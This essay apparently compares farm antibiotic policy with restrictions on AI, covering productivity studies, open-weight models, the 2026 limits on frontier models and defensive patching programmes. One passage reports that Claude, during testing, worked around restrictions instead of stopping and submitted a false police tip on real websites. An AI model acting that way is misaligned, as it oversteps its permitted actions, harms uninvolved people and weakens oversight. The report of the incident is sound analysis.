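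Nobody can say which policy saved more lives per euro. Denmark had few resistant infections of the relevant kind to begin with, so there is no count of patients the withdrawal protected, and new antibiotics often reach the market without good evidence that they save lives. But the cost of a ban rises with the number of animals it covers, while the cost of developing a drug is nearly the same whether a thousand people need it or a million. New drugs therefore look better the more widespread the danger already is.

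### When does restriction pay?

A simple model brings these considerations together. For each use of a drug, let *d* be the external cost, *v* the value that the user loses by giving it up, and *c* the cost of enforcing the rule. Let *s* be the share of the harm that returns through substitution, weighted by how harmful the replacements are. Restriction pays when

(1 − *s*) × *d* > *v* + *c*

The left-hand side is the harm the rule removes after substitution, and the right-hand side is what the rule costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* = 3, *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.2. With no substitution, the rule removes 3 units of harm at a cost of 1.2. If half the harm comes back, it removes 1.5 units, which is still more than the cost. If 60% comes back, it removes 1.2 units, which equals the cost, so restriction is worthwhile only if *s*, the share that comes back, is below 0.6.

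Now suppose that a countermeasure, such as a new drug, has already reduced the harm from each use. There is less left for restriction to prevent, but the rule costs users as much as before. With *v* and *c* unchanged, the results are:

| Harm left per use (*d*) | Restriction pays if *s* is below |
|---|---|
| 3 (no countermeasure) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 (countermeasure halves the harm) | 0.2 |
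| 1.2 | never |

A good countermeasure can therefore make a ban not worthwhile. If 30% of the harm returns through substitution, restriction alone leaves society 0.9 better off per use (0.7 × 3 − 1.2). A countermeasure that halves the harm leaves society 1.5 better off, minus its own cost, so it beats restriction if it costs less than 0.6 per use. Adding the ban would then leave society slightly worse off, because it would prevent 1.05 of the remaining harm but cost 1.2.

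Animal vaccines and farm hygiene reduce *v*, because a farmer whose animals rarely fall ill loses little by giving up routine drugs. If *v* falls from 1 to 0.3 in the example and *d* stays at 3, restriction is worthwhile as long as *s* is below 0.83. Once vaccines worked, Norwegian salmon farmers had so little to lose that they stopped most of their antibiotic use. New animal vaccines therefore strengthen the case for a farm ban, unlike new hospital drugs, which weaken it at least while they keep working.

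The value of *d* for Danish pigs is unknown, but we can calculate how large it had to be for the withdrawal to be worth its cost. If *v* was 7.75 kroner a pig and enforcement cost 1 krone a pig, which is a guess, the growth promoters had to do about 9 kroner of harm per pig with substitution at 0.05 (measured in days), or about 16 kroner with substitution at 0.44 (measured in tonnes). Over 22.5 million pigs, that is about 210 to 350 million kroner a year, or 40 to 65 kroner for each person in Denmark.

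A ban on growth promoters seems worth its cost even if it preserves only a small share of the value of antibiotics. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Hollis and Ahmed tried to estimate the total value of working antibiotics. They assumed that antibiotics add 2 to 10 years to the average American's life and that a year of life is worth $100,000. For 300 million people, this gives $60 trillion to $300 trillion. Losing 1% of that value would cost at least $600 billion. A ban on growth promoters that cost $2.5 billion a year would take 240 years to cost that much.

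This argument is weaker than it looks because nobody knows what share of the stock is used up by growth promoters. Losing one drug also does less harm than its share of the total suggests if doctors have an alternative. The harm varies by drug too, so withdrawing avoparcin and tylosin is much more likely to have passed the test than withdrawing olaquindox, which doctors do not use.

### When use wears out the countermeasure

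The table assumes that a countermeasure goes on working. Antibiotics do not, and the more people use them the sooner they fail. Laxminarayan and Brown (2000), in *Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, treat a drug's effectiveness as a stock, like ore in a mine, that each treatment depletes. Let *w* be the share of infections that the drug can still cure and *f* the share of infected patients who receive it. In their model,

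rate of change of *w* = −*f* × *w* × (1 − *w*)

The decline starts slowly, because at first there are few resistant bacteria to select for. It is fastest when half of infections are resistant, and then it slows. With steady use, a drug takes about as long to go from 99.9% effective to 99% as from 99% to 90%. Falling from 90% to 10% takes less than twice as long as either of those steps. A drug can therefore look almost unaffected for much of its useful life, which may help explain why doctors in the 1950s felt safe.

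In this model, each treatment makes the drug slightly less effective for later patients, a loss economists call a user cost. Laxminarayan and Brown worked out how a hospital should divide its treatments between two drugs, taking this loss into account. They used records of *Pseudomonas* infections at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where gentamicin worked against 81% of the bacteria and tobramycin against 96%.

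Ignoring price, the hospital should use only tobramycin until its effectiveness had dropped to 81%, and then use both drugs. But a course of gentamicin cost 96 cents and a course of tobramycin $43. If both drugs start out equally effective and a cure is worth $200, the hospital should use only gentamicin for nine months and then bring in tobramycin. If a cure is worth $2,000, the difference in price hardly affects the choice. In the simulations, infections fall when the hospital starts using the drugs and then rise again as resistance builds up. A second drug delays this rise but does not prevent it.

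User cost, the damage that each use does to a drug's future effectiveness, restores much of the case for restriction. Suppose that a new drug halves the harm from each farm use to 1.5, but each use also does 1 unit of this damage. Restriction prevents both harms, so it is worthwhile when (1 − *s*) × 2.5 is more than 1.2, which means *s* must be below 0.52. If the drug lasted for ever, *s* would have to be below 0.2. These numbers are again illustrative.

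Using an antibiotic in animal feed can make a new hospital antibiotic less effective if the farm drug favours resistance to the hospital drug. It often does, as virginiamycin did in Denmark for a newer hospital streptogramin. In such cases, a government that pays for a new antibiotic while allowing related drugs in feed shortens the new drug's useful life. Vaccines are much less exposed to this problem, because microbes seldom evolve around them as quickly as bacteria do around antibiotics.

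Uncertainty about research is another reason to restrict use. Secchi and Babcock modelled a planner who decides how many people to treat with an existing drug and how much to spend on finding a replacement. If the planner knows the research will succeed, and cares as much about future patients as present ones, the share of people treated can stay constant. If success is uncertain, the planner should treat a shrinking share of people and spend more on research over time, because it is not safe to use up the old drug when a new one may not come. In the 1950s people relied on new drugs to replace the old ones, and this worked for only about 20 years.

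Both models treat lost effectiveness as gone for good. Laxminarayan and Brown made this assumption even though their own hospital data indicated that resistant bacteria were at a significant disadvantage without the drug. The falls in resistance on Danish farms also suggest that a drug can regain some of its effectiveness once its use is restricted, which makes restriction more valuable than the models imply. But Laxminarayan and Brown note that a drug regains its effectiveness much more slowly than it loses it, and that resistance returns faster the second time.

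### A fee instead of a ban

All these calculations require an estimate of *v*, which a government can easily get wrong, as the early forecasts for American farms show. A fee avoids the need for that estimate. If every buyer of antibiotics for use outside human medicine has to pay for the damage, only those who gain more than the fee will keep buying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three farmers each use a kilogram of a drug that does $50 of harm per kilogram. The drug is worth $10 to one farmer, $60 to another and $300 to the third, whose herd is often ill. With no policy, the farmers gain $370 and the public loses $150, so society is $220 better off. A ban reduces that net gain to zero. A fee of $50 per kilogram stops only the farmer who gains $10, and society ends up $260 better off. Officials can set this fee without knowing anything about the three farms.

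The fee loses its advantage over a ban when nearly all users gain less than the harm they do. If the drug had been worth $10, $20 and $30 to the three farmers, a $50 fee would have stopped them all, just as a ban would. Danish farmers raising finishing pigs and chickens seem closer to this case, since they lost almost nothing by giving up growth promoters.

Hollis and Ahmed see other advantages in a fee. Governments can collect it from a small number of manufacturers and importers, so it is easier to enforce than a rule that covers every farm. It also applies whatever the drug is used for, so nobody could avoid it by relabelling growth promotion as prevention. The World Bank has supported the idea of putting the revenue into a global fund for drug discovery, according to ILRI (2017), a livestock research institute in Kenya.

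They also think a fee would spread more easily between countries, because finance ministries would want the revenue, whereas a ban raises farmers' costs and earns the government nothing. That is plausible, but farmers who pay the fee would still compete with farmers in countries without one, and they would lobby against it as they did against bans.

How much a fee would reduce antibiotic use is very uncertain. Hollis and Ahmed calculated what it would take to raise $500 million a year in the United States, where farmers were paying an average of 2.3 cents for a daily dose (by the standard for people). They considered two possible responses by farmers:

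| | Farmers hardly respond to price | Farmers respond more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per daily dose | 5.25 cents | 11.4 cents |
| Fall in use | 11% | 59% |
| Added cost of producing food, including the fee | $524 million | $710 million |

They think the weak response is realistic because the drugs are so cheap compared with their value to farmers. If so, a fee that more than tripled the average price would cut use by only slightly more than a tenth. The fee would be a good way to pay for research, but it would do little to reduce resistance.

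Hollis and Ahmed conclude that a fee would cost farming much less than a ban. The comparison is uneven, because a ban on growth promoters would remove about three-quarters of the use. It also relies on the National Research Council's forecast, which Danish experience has undermined. If growth promoters are worth $120 to $250 a kilogram to farmers, most farmers would pay a fee that averages $42 to $90 a kilogram. If they are worth much less, a fee would work well, but a ban would also be cheap.

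The fee's purposes also conflict, because the more it discourages farmers from buying antibiotics, the less money it raises for research. Under the strong response, the fee per dose has to be more than twice as high to raise the same money.

The right rate is also hard to set. Hollis and Ahmed accept that an ideal fee would match the resistance each use causes, but nobody can measure that, so they propose charging by quantity. A flat fee per dose raises the prices of the cheapest drugs by the largest proportion. A fee of 5.25 cents would nearly triple the price of tetracycline, from $28 to about $80 a kilogram, but would raise the price of cephalosporins, which doctors are much keener to protect, by only a quarter, from $75 to $94. Officials could correct this by weighting the fee, as Denmark weights drugs in its yellow-card scheme, but they would then again have to judge which uses matter.

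The fee would also apply to ionophores, which people do not take. Hollis and Ahmed want to include them because parasites become resistant to them and farmers need them against disease. But chicken farmers turned to ionophores when they gave up other drugs. At 5.25 cents a dose their price would more than double, and a farmer would have less reason to choose them over tetracycline. The evidence that narasin can preserve vancomycin resistance justifies some fee on ionophores, though probably a lower one than on drugs that doctors use.

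Some objections from farming are weaker. *Should you pay more to use antibiotics*, an article in the American dairy magazine *Hoard's Dairyman*, questions the claim that animals account for 80% of American antibiotic sales, which Hollis and Ahmed use to support the fee. Leaving out ionophores only reduces the share to 74%. The fee would also do little to discourage farmers from treating sick animals, because finished medicines cost 10 to 20 times as much as the bulk drug. A fee that nearly triples the price of bulk tetracycline would add only about 9% to 19% to the price of a tetracycline medicine.

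Weldon and colleagues warn that a tax on antibiotics could work in some places but not others. A fee collected at the factory or the border does little where farmers can buy smuggled or unlicensed drugs. In poor countries, it could make treatment too expensive for farmers who already use too few antibiotics.

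## What happens when access to AI or its use is restricted?

Restrictions on AI have so far been shorter and narrower than the farm bans, and the best-studied one lasted four weeks. As with the farm bans, we can still learn roughly what users lose, what they use instead and whether they comply. Programmers probably lose less than they say they would, though the loss seems to be growing. Replacements appear within months, because some developers release models that anyone can download. Compliance is easy to achieve when a company switches off its own model, but much harder when a rule forbids using AI for a particular purpose.

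### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on the scale that it did. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Two economists at Monash University used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian users with users in nearby countries before and after the block. If the Italians' output changed and their neighbours' did not, the block was the likely cause.

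Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed just over 8,000 GitHub users around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. That estimate is shaky because only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and three other measures of their activity showed no significant change. Users without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

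The economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users over four working days on either side of the block, and no longer found an overall loss of output. After the block, Italian users were about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a reported bug, on a given day. But those who had joined GitHub since 2017 were about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code.

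Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been making mistakes that beginners could not spot. They cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also simply have distracted the beginners. Either way, the result is out of date because current models are far better at programming.

The block also left people with alternatives. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, as did Claude and Google's Bard. Many people also looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of the less easily blocked entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. Searches don't prove use, and many employers forbid such tools on work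 computers, so much of the evasion probably happened at home.

The study therefore measured what happened when programmers lost one of several tools for a few days. Danish farmers were in a similar position in 1995, when they lost avoparcin but could still buy tylosin.

### What programmers gain from AI

Another way to estimate the loss is to have people do some of their work without AI. METR, an American research group that measures what AI models can do, tried this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. Each listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the programmers thought it had made them roughly a fifth faster.

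*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second attempt to measure how AI affects programmers' speed, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part before finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time, and the 47 newcomers finished 4% faster. Both results are also consistent with AI having no effect on speed.

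METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Reluctance to work without AI suggests that it is valuable, but people in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

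People report much larger gains from AI than studies measure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI to do extra tasks that matter less. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, but the dashboard may never have been worth a week's work.

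The survey's median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Firms also gain less from AI coding tools than individual programmers' output suggests. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but software output rose by less. Where firms used AI agents, checking the code took longer and more of it needed revision. Similarly, growth promoters had appeared to help young pigs more in Danish experiments than on ordinary farms.

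Most proposals would restrict only the newest models, so the loss to users is the difference between a new model and the one before it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. METR gave people eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so people worked about 1.8 times as fast with the model released four months later.

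This pilot covered one task with a clear numerical goal, which probably suits AI unusually well. The newer model may add nothing when summarising emails. But given this result, researchers would probably lose more by giving up frontier models than Danish farmers lost by giving up growth promoters in older pigs.

AI companies have the most to lose from restrictions on their own use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. If so, a rule that delayed such use would slow the company's progress substantially. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most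 informative.

### How soon a replacement appears

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw access. It gives AI users an alternative to a restricted model, roughly as a vet's prescription gave Danish farmers another way to get similar drugs. How well it replaces the restricted model depends on how far it lags behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag behind closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities and finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Most earlier releases were two to six months behind when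 they came out. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind their internal work is probably longer.

| Ability compared | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, best open-weight model | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General, best American open-weight model | Raschka, December 2026 | 177 days |
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
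| Cybersecurity | AISI, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two cybersecurity figures come from different tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks and a few simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

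*Open-weight models*, a page by the American research group Epoch AI, gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later version. The gap may have widened again after the summer, or the tests may differ. AISI had warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing.

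Replacements are often cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Replacements are also less safe. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks testers set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai cannot monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers, and those users can remove any safeguards.

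Not everyone can switch to the strongest open-weight models at once, because they need expensive computers that most people would have to rent. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card matched frontier models within a year of their release.

### A rule that binds only some companies

Suppose a government stops closed providers from offering some dangerous ability to customers they have not checked, and open-weight models lag six months behind. The rule is fully effective for the first six months because those customers have no equivalent to turn to. After that, they can switch to open-weight models.

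The measure of substitution used for antibiotics applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open-weight models catch up after six months, that 60% of the harmful use then moves to them, and that each such use does 1.5 times as much harm because nobody is watching. From then on, 90% of the harm comes back (0.6 × 1.5). Counting the first six months, when there is no replacement, 45% comes back over a one-year rule and about 68% over a two-year rule.

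In the earlier worked example, restriction stopped being worthwhile once more than 60% of the harm returned. On those numbers, a one-year rule is worthwhile but a two-year rule is not, because nearly all of the benefit comes in the first six months, while law-abiding users lose out for as long as the rule lasts. That favours short delays for dangerous new abilities, provided somebody uses the time to prepare. AISI also describes the lag as a window in which defenders can act.

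The result depends heavily on the 60%, which nobody has measured. Criminals have a strong reason to switch, but someone who uses an agent to compare hotel prices on the open internet probably doesn't, and would accept the provider's limits. Rules on routine low-value uses may therefore cause much less switching than rules against attackers, although low prices could still tempt ordinary users towards open-weight models.

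The effect of a restriction also depends on which countries' developers it covers. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the frontier, but Kimi, a foreign one, is only three months behind. Even if the United States bound every American developer, open or closed, the best model outside the rule would still be only three months behind. The EU can demand certificates for imported meat, but people can download a foreign model without any border inspection.

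A restriction could also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models partly on the output of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, and would have less to learn from while the stronger model is unavailable. The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation.

### Do people comply?

As on farms, compliance is easier to check when a rule bans a product than when it bans a purpose. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, both announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

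A school can block chatbots on its own computers, but it cannot see what a child does on a phone at home, much as Italian employers could control little beyond office machines. Results are not yet available. A good evaluation would need to record use at home, because a fall in use at school could mean that children were using chatbots at home instead.

What students lose when AI is restricted depends on how they were using it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A ban on all student use stops both, which would be a poor choice if schools could tell them apart, but often they cannot.

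European bans on particular uses of AI also vary in how easily they can be enforced. The ban on apps that make sexualised images is too new to have an enforcement record, but inspectors can check compliance by asking an app for such an image, without knowing anything about its users. The older ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities is harder to enforce because it depends on whether a product distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, and most of the evidence for that is in the company's own data. Since August 2025, national regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, but a high maximum fine does little if nobody can detect the offence.

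Identity checks, such as the sign-up for OpenAI's Daybreak programme, don't require a company to judge what each customer will use the AI for. They work like a vet's prescription and have a similar weakness, because AI companies earn money from every customer they approve, as Danish vets once did from every sale of antibiotics. Approved access can also reach the wrong people. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, some of the attackers behind the autumn's rise in AI-assisted hacking were using illicitly resold access.

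Voluntary checks also last only as long as the company wants them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading American developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for binding rules, so it has reason to judge the developers harshly.

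### The June 2026 limits on Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. President Trump's executive order on frontier models, signed on 2 June, stated that it created no compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, is the fullest critical account.

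The restriction applied to models, so everyone who used Fable lost it, whether they were looking for security flaws or planning a holiday. Anthropic complied quickly because it runs the models on computers it controls and could turn them off. In that respect, the restriction was more like Denmark's withdrawal of a feed additive than America's attempt to ban one use of farm antibiotics.

Anthropic and its customers bore most of the loss. By Raschka's dating, Fable 5 had reached its score on the index, as a public model, only three days before the controls, so few people can have come to depend on it. A successor, Fable 5.1, was public by 1 September, so the public went without a Fable model for at most eleven or twelve weeks. Judging by METR's pilot, a programmer who would have spent four hours a week using Fable 5 on work like METR's task would need a little over seven hours with Opus 4.6.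 Over eleven weeks the programmer would lose about 36 hours, or nearly a working week, though most people would have lost far less.

OpenAI's customers also had to wait for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a wide release. That 12-day delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed for AI research.

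It is unknown whether the limits prevented any attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued on 26 June that it was already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, because free models had caught up. AISI's tests suggest that this was premature. The best open-weight model it tested that summer performed like closed models from between November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos's jump in April. By October, though, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure matched the best closed models of March or April. So the June limits could have kept such an ability scarce for perhaps half a year, but only if they had lasted that long, and at least for Fable they did not.

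The value of the limits therefore depends on what people did with the time. Anthropic could have strengthened Fable's safeguards, and companies with early access could have repaired their software. A count of the attacks that never happened would not include either improvement.

Critics objected more to the procedure than to the decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too, but objects that officials acted without clear authority from Congress and could favour friendly companies. It reports that the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for such models in early August but did not publish it. ARI wants a defined procedure for pausing or restricting a model that poses substantial risks. Secrecy makes the policy hard to evaluate because outsiders cannot tell what the American programme requires, whereas Danish farmers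 knew the yellow-card thresholds in advance.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Four months later, Anthropic restricted its own testing of Claude. On 9 October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

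In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* reports that the police marked it as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". The harm was small, but it fell on people who had no part in the test and could not refuse it, which makes it an externality of the same kind as the farmers'.

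The suspension restricted how Anthropic tested its models, but customers could still give Claude access to the internet. The direct burden fell on Anthropic, whose researchers have to test with simulated websites or none. That can make the tests less informative. AISI says its own simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network, and a model might behave well on an imitation website and badly on a real one. If so, the restriction also puts the public at some risk, because Anthropic could miss a fault before release.

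The rule should be easy to follow, because one company controls every test and can cut the connection for all of them. While it lasts, it should prevent almost all accidents of this kind during tests. But the suspension does not cover Anthropic's internal use of Claude, where the company had also reported incidents, and its customers run agents on the same models with live internet access. An internal test is also much easier to give up than a product that customers pay for.

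## What can spending on defences against AI misuse achieve?

If a limit on a dangerous model holds for only a few months, a lot depends on what defenders do in that time. So far, spending on defences has worked best for organisations that already had people to look after their systems. Large companies now use AI to find and repair flaws in their software much faster than before. Volunteers who maintain free software have received reports of about 5,000 possible flaws, and Anthropic has confirmed repairs for about one in eight. Defences against engineered diseases are at an earlier stage, and the newest grants for them are too recent to judge.

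### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), computer scientists at Princeton, argue for defences in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. They oppose relying on nonproliferation, which means limiting who has dangerous AI by restricting what companies may release.

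Kapoor and Narayanan first argue that such limits would not last long. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and the two put the gap between the best models and the ones anyone can use at a few months at most. Testers measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking, which is a little longer but still supports their argument.

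They also think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One advance that made models much cheaper to train could defeat the limits, and a society that had relied on them would have no other defences ready. To keep the limits working, governments would have to extend them to open-weight models, then to paid access, and perhaps to the movement of researchers. Their historical example is encryption software, which the US government put under export controls. The government also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

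The prediction that controls would keep growing is harder to support than the claim that they leak. After the June 2026 limits on Mythos and Fable, which postdate the essay, the public had a Fable model again within three months, though one episode doesn't settle the matter.

Defences, by contrast, work wherever the threat comes from. Once a flaw is fixed, neither a teenager nor a foreign intelligence service can use it, whichever AI model they have. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the history of software testing. Anyone can download fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, and for years these have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

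Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. Another weakness of the comparison with fuzzers is that a fuzzer only finds a fault, and a person must still work out how to exploit it. Mythos Preview completed both simulated multi-step attacks set by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's defence programme. The skill that attacks required used to keep them rare, and a tool that does most of the attacker's work reduces that requirement more than a fuzzer does.

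### Why governments spend too little on defences

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it needs so many people to cooperate. In the United States, Congress has to pass laws and approve funding, agencies have to work together, and warnings and help have to reach thousands of schools, hospitals and local offices. Decades of added procedure have given many of these people a way to block or delay a plan. But a president can act alone to restrict a handful of AI companies, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Such restrictions also feel fair, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

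This explains Washington's underspending better than everyone else's. Private organisations underspend too, though they don't need a vote in Congress to buy better security. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. External costs probably play a part. When a small firm's weak security lets an attacker reach its customers' data, the customers bear much of the loss, so the firm has too little reason to pay for better security. Smoother policymaking would not change that unless the government also made such firms pay for the harm or helped them prevent it.

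### Thompson's objection and the value of a head start

The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, agrees with them that AI has so far had ordinary effects on jobs, but he disagrees about its danger. He argues that AI systems develop abilities their makers do not foresee, and that some of these could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks this sets AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies and justifies "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan object that he never makes clear what the regulations would be, so nobody can tell how far they would go.

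Thompson's point about surprise is a problem for resilience, because nobody can fund a specific defence against an ability that nobody expects. Writing a rule against such an ability is just as hard. The obvious answer is to test each new model before release and delay it if the tests reveal something dangerous.

Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos. In May 2026 it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards that could prevent serious misuse of such a model. It therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had an equivalent tool. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with this reasoning. They think testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They and Thompson therefore disagree mainly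 about limits meant to last. On either view, a short delay is worthwhile if defenders can repair enough before it ends.

### From finding a flaw to repairing it everywhere

Once a possible flaw in software has been found, someone has to reproduce it to check that it is real, judge how serious it is and make sure that nobody has already dealt with it. They then tell the software's maintainers in private, so that attackers don't hear of it first. The maintainers write, test and release a repair, called a patch, which everyone who uses the software then has to install. Attackers also learn where to look from the announcement that comes with the patch, so anyone who installs it late may be in more danger than before.

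By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic plans to cut the period to 30 days for serious flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period puts more pressure on maintainers to act, but gives teams that are already behind less time to fix the flaw.

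One flaw that Mythos found was in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have released a patch, but it protects a device only once the manufacturer passes it on and the owner installs it. Some old devices will probably never get it.

### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with twelve large technology partners and later opened it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Within a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of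 its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

These organisations own their code and employ people to repair it. Anthropic's business customers do too, and they patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model that was already on general sale.

Fixes have come much more slowly in open-source software, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

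Anthropic gave some fair reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still well within the 90 days, and some patches appear without an announcement, so Anthropic's count probably missed a few. But the company also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

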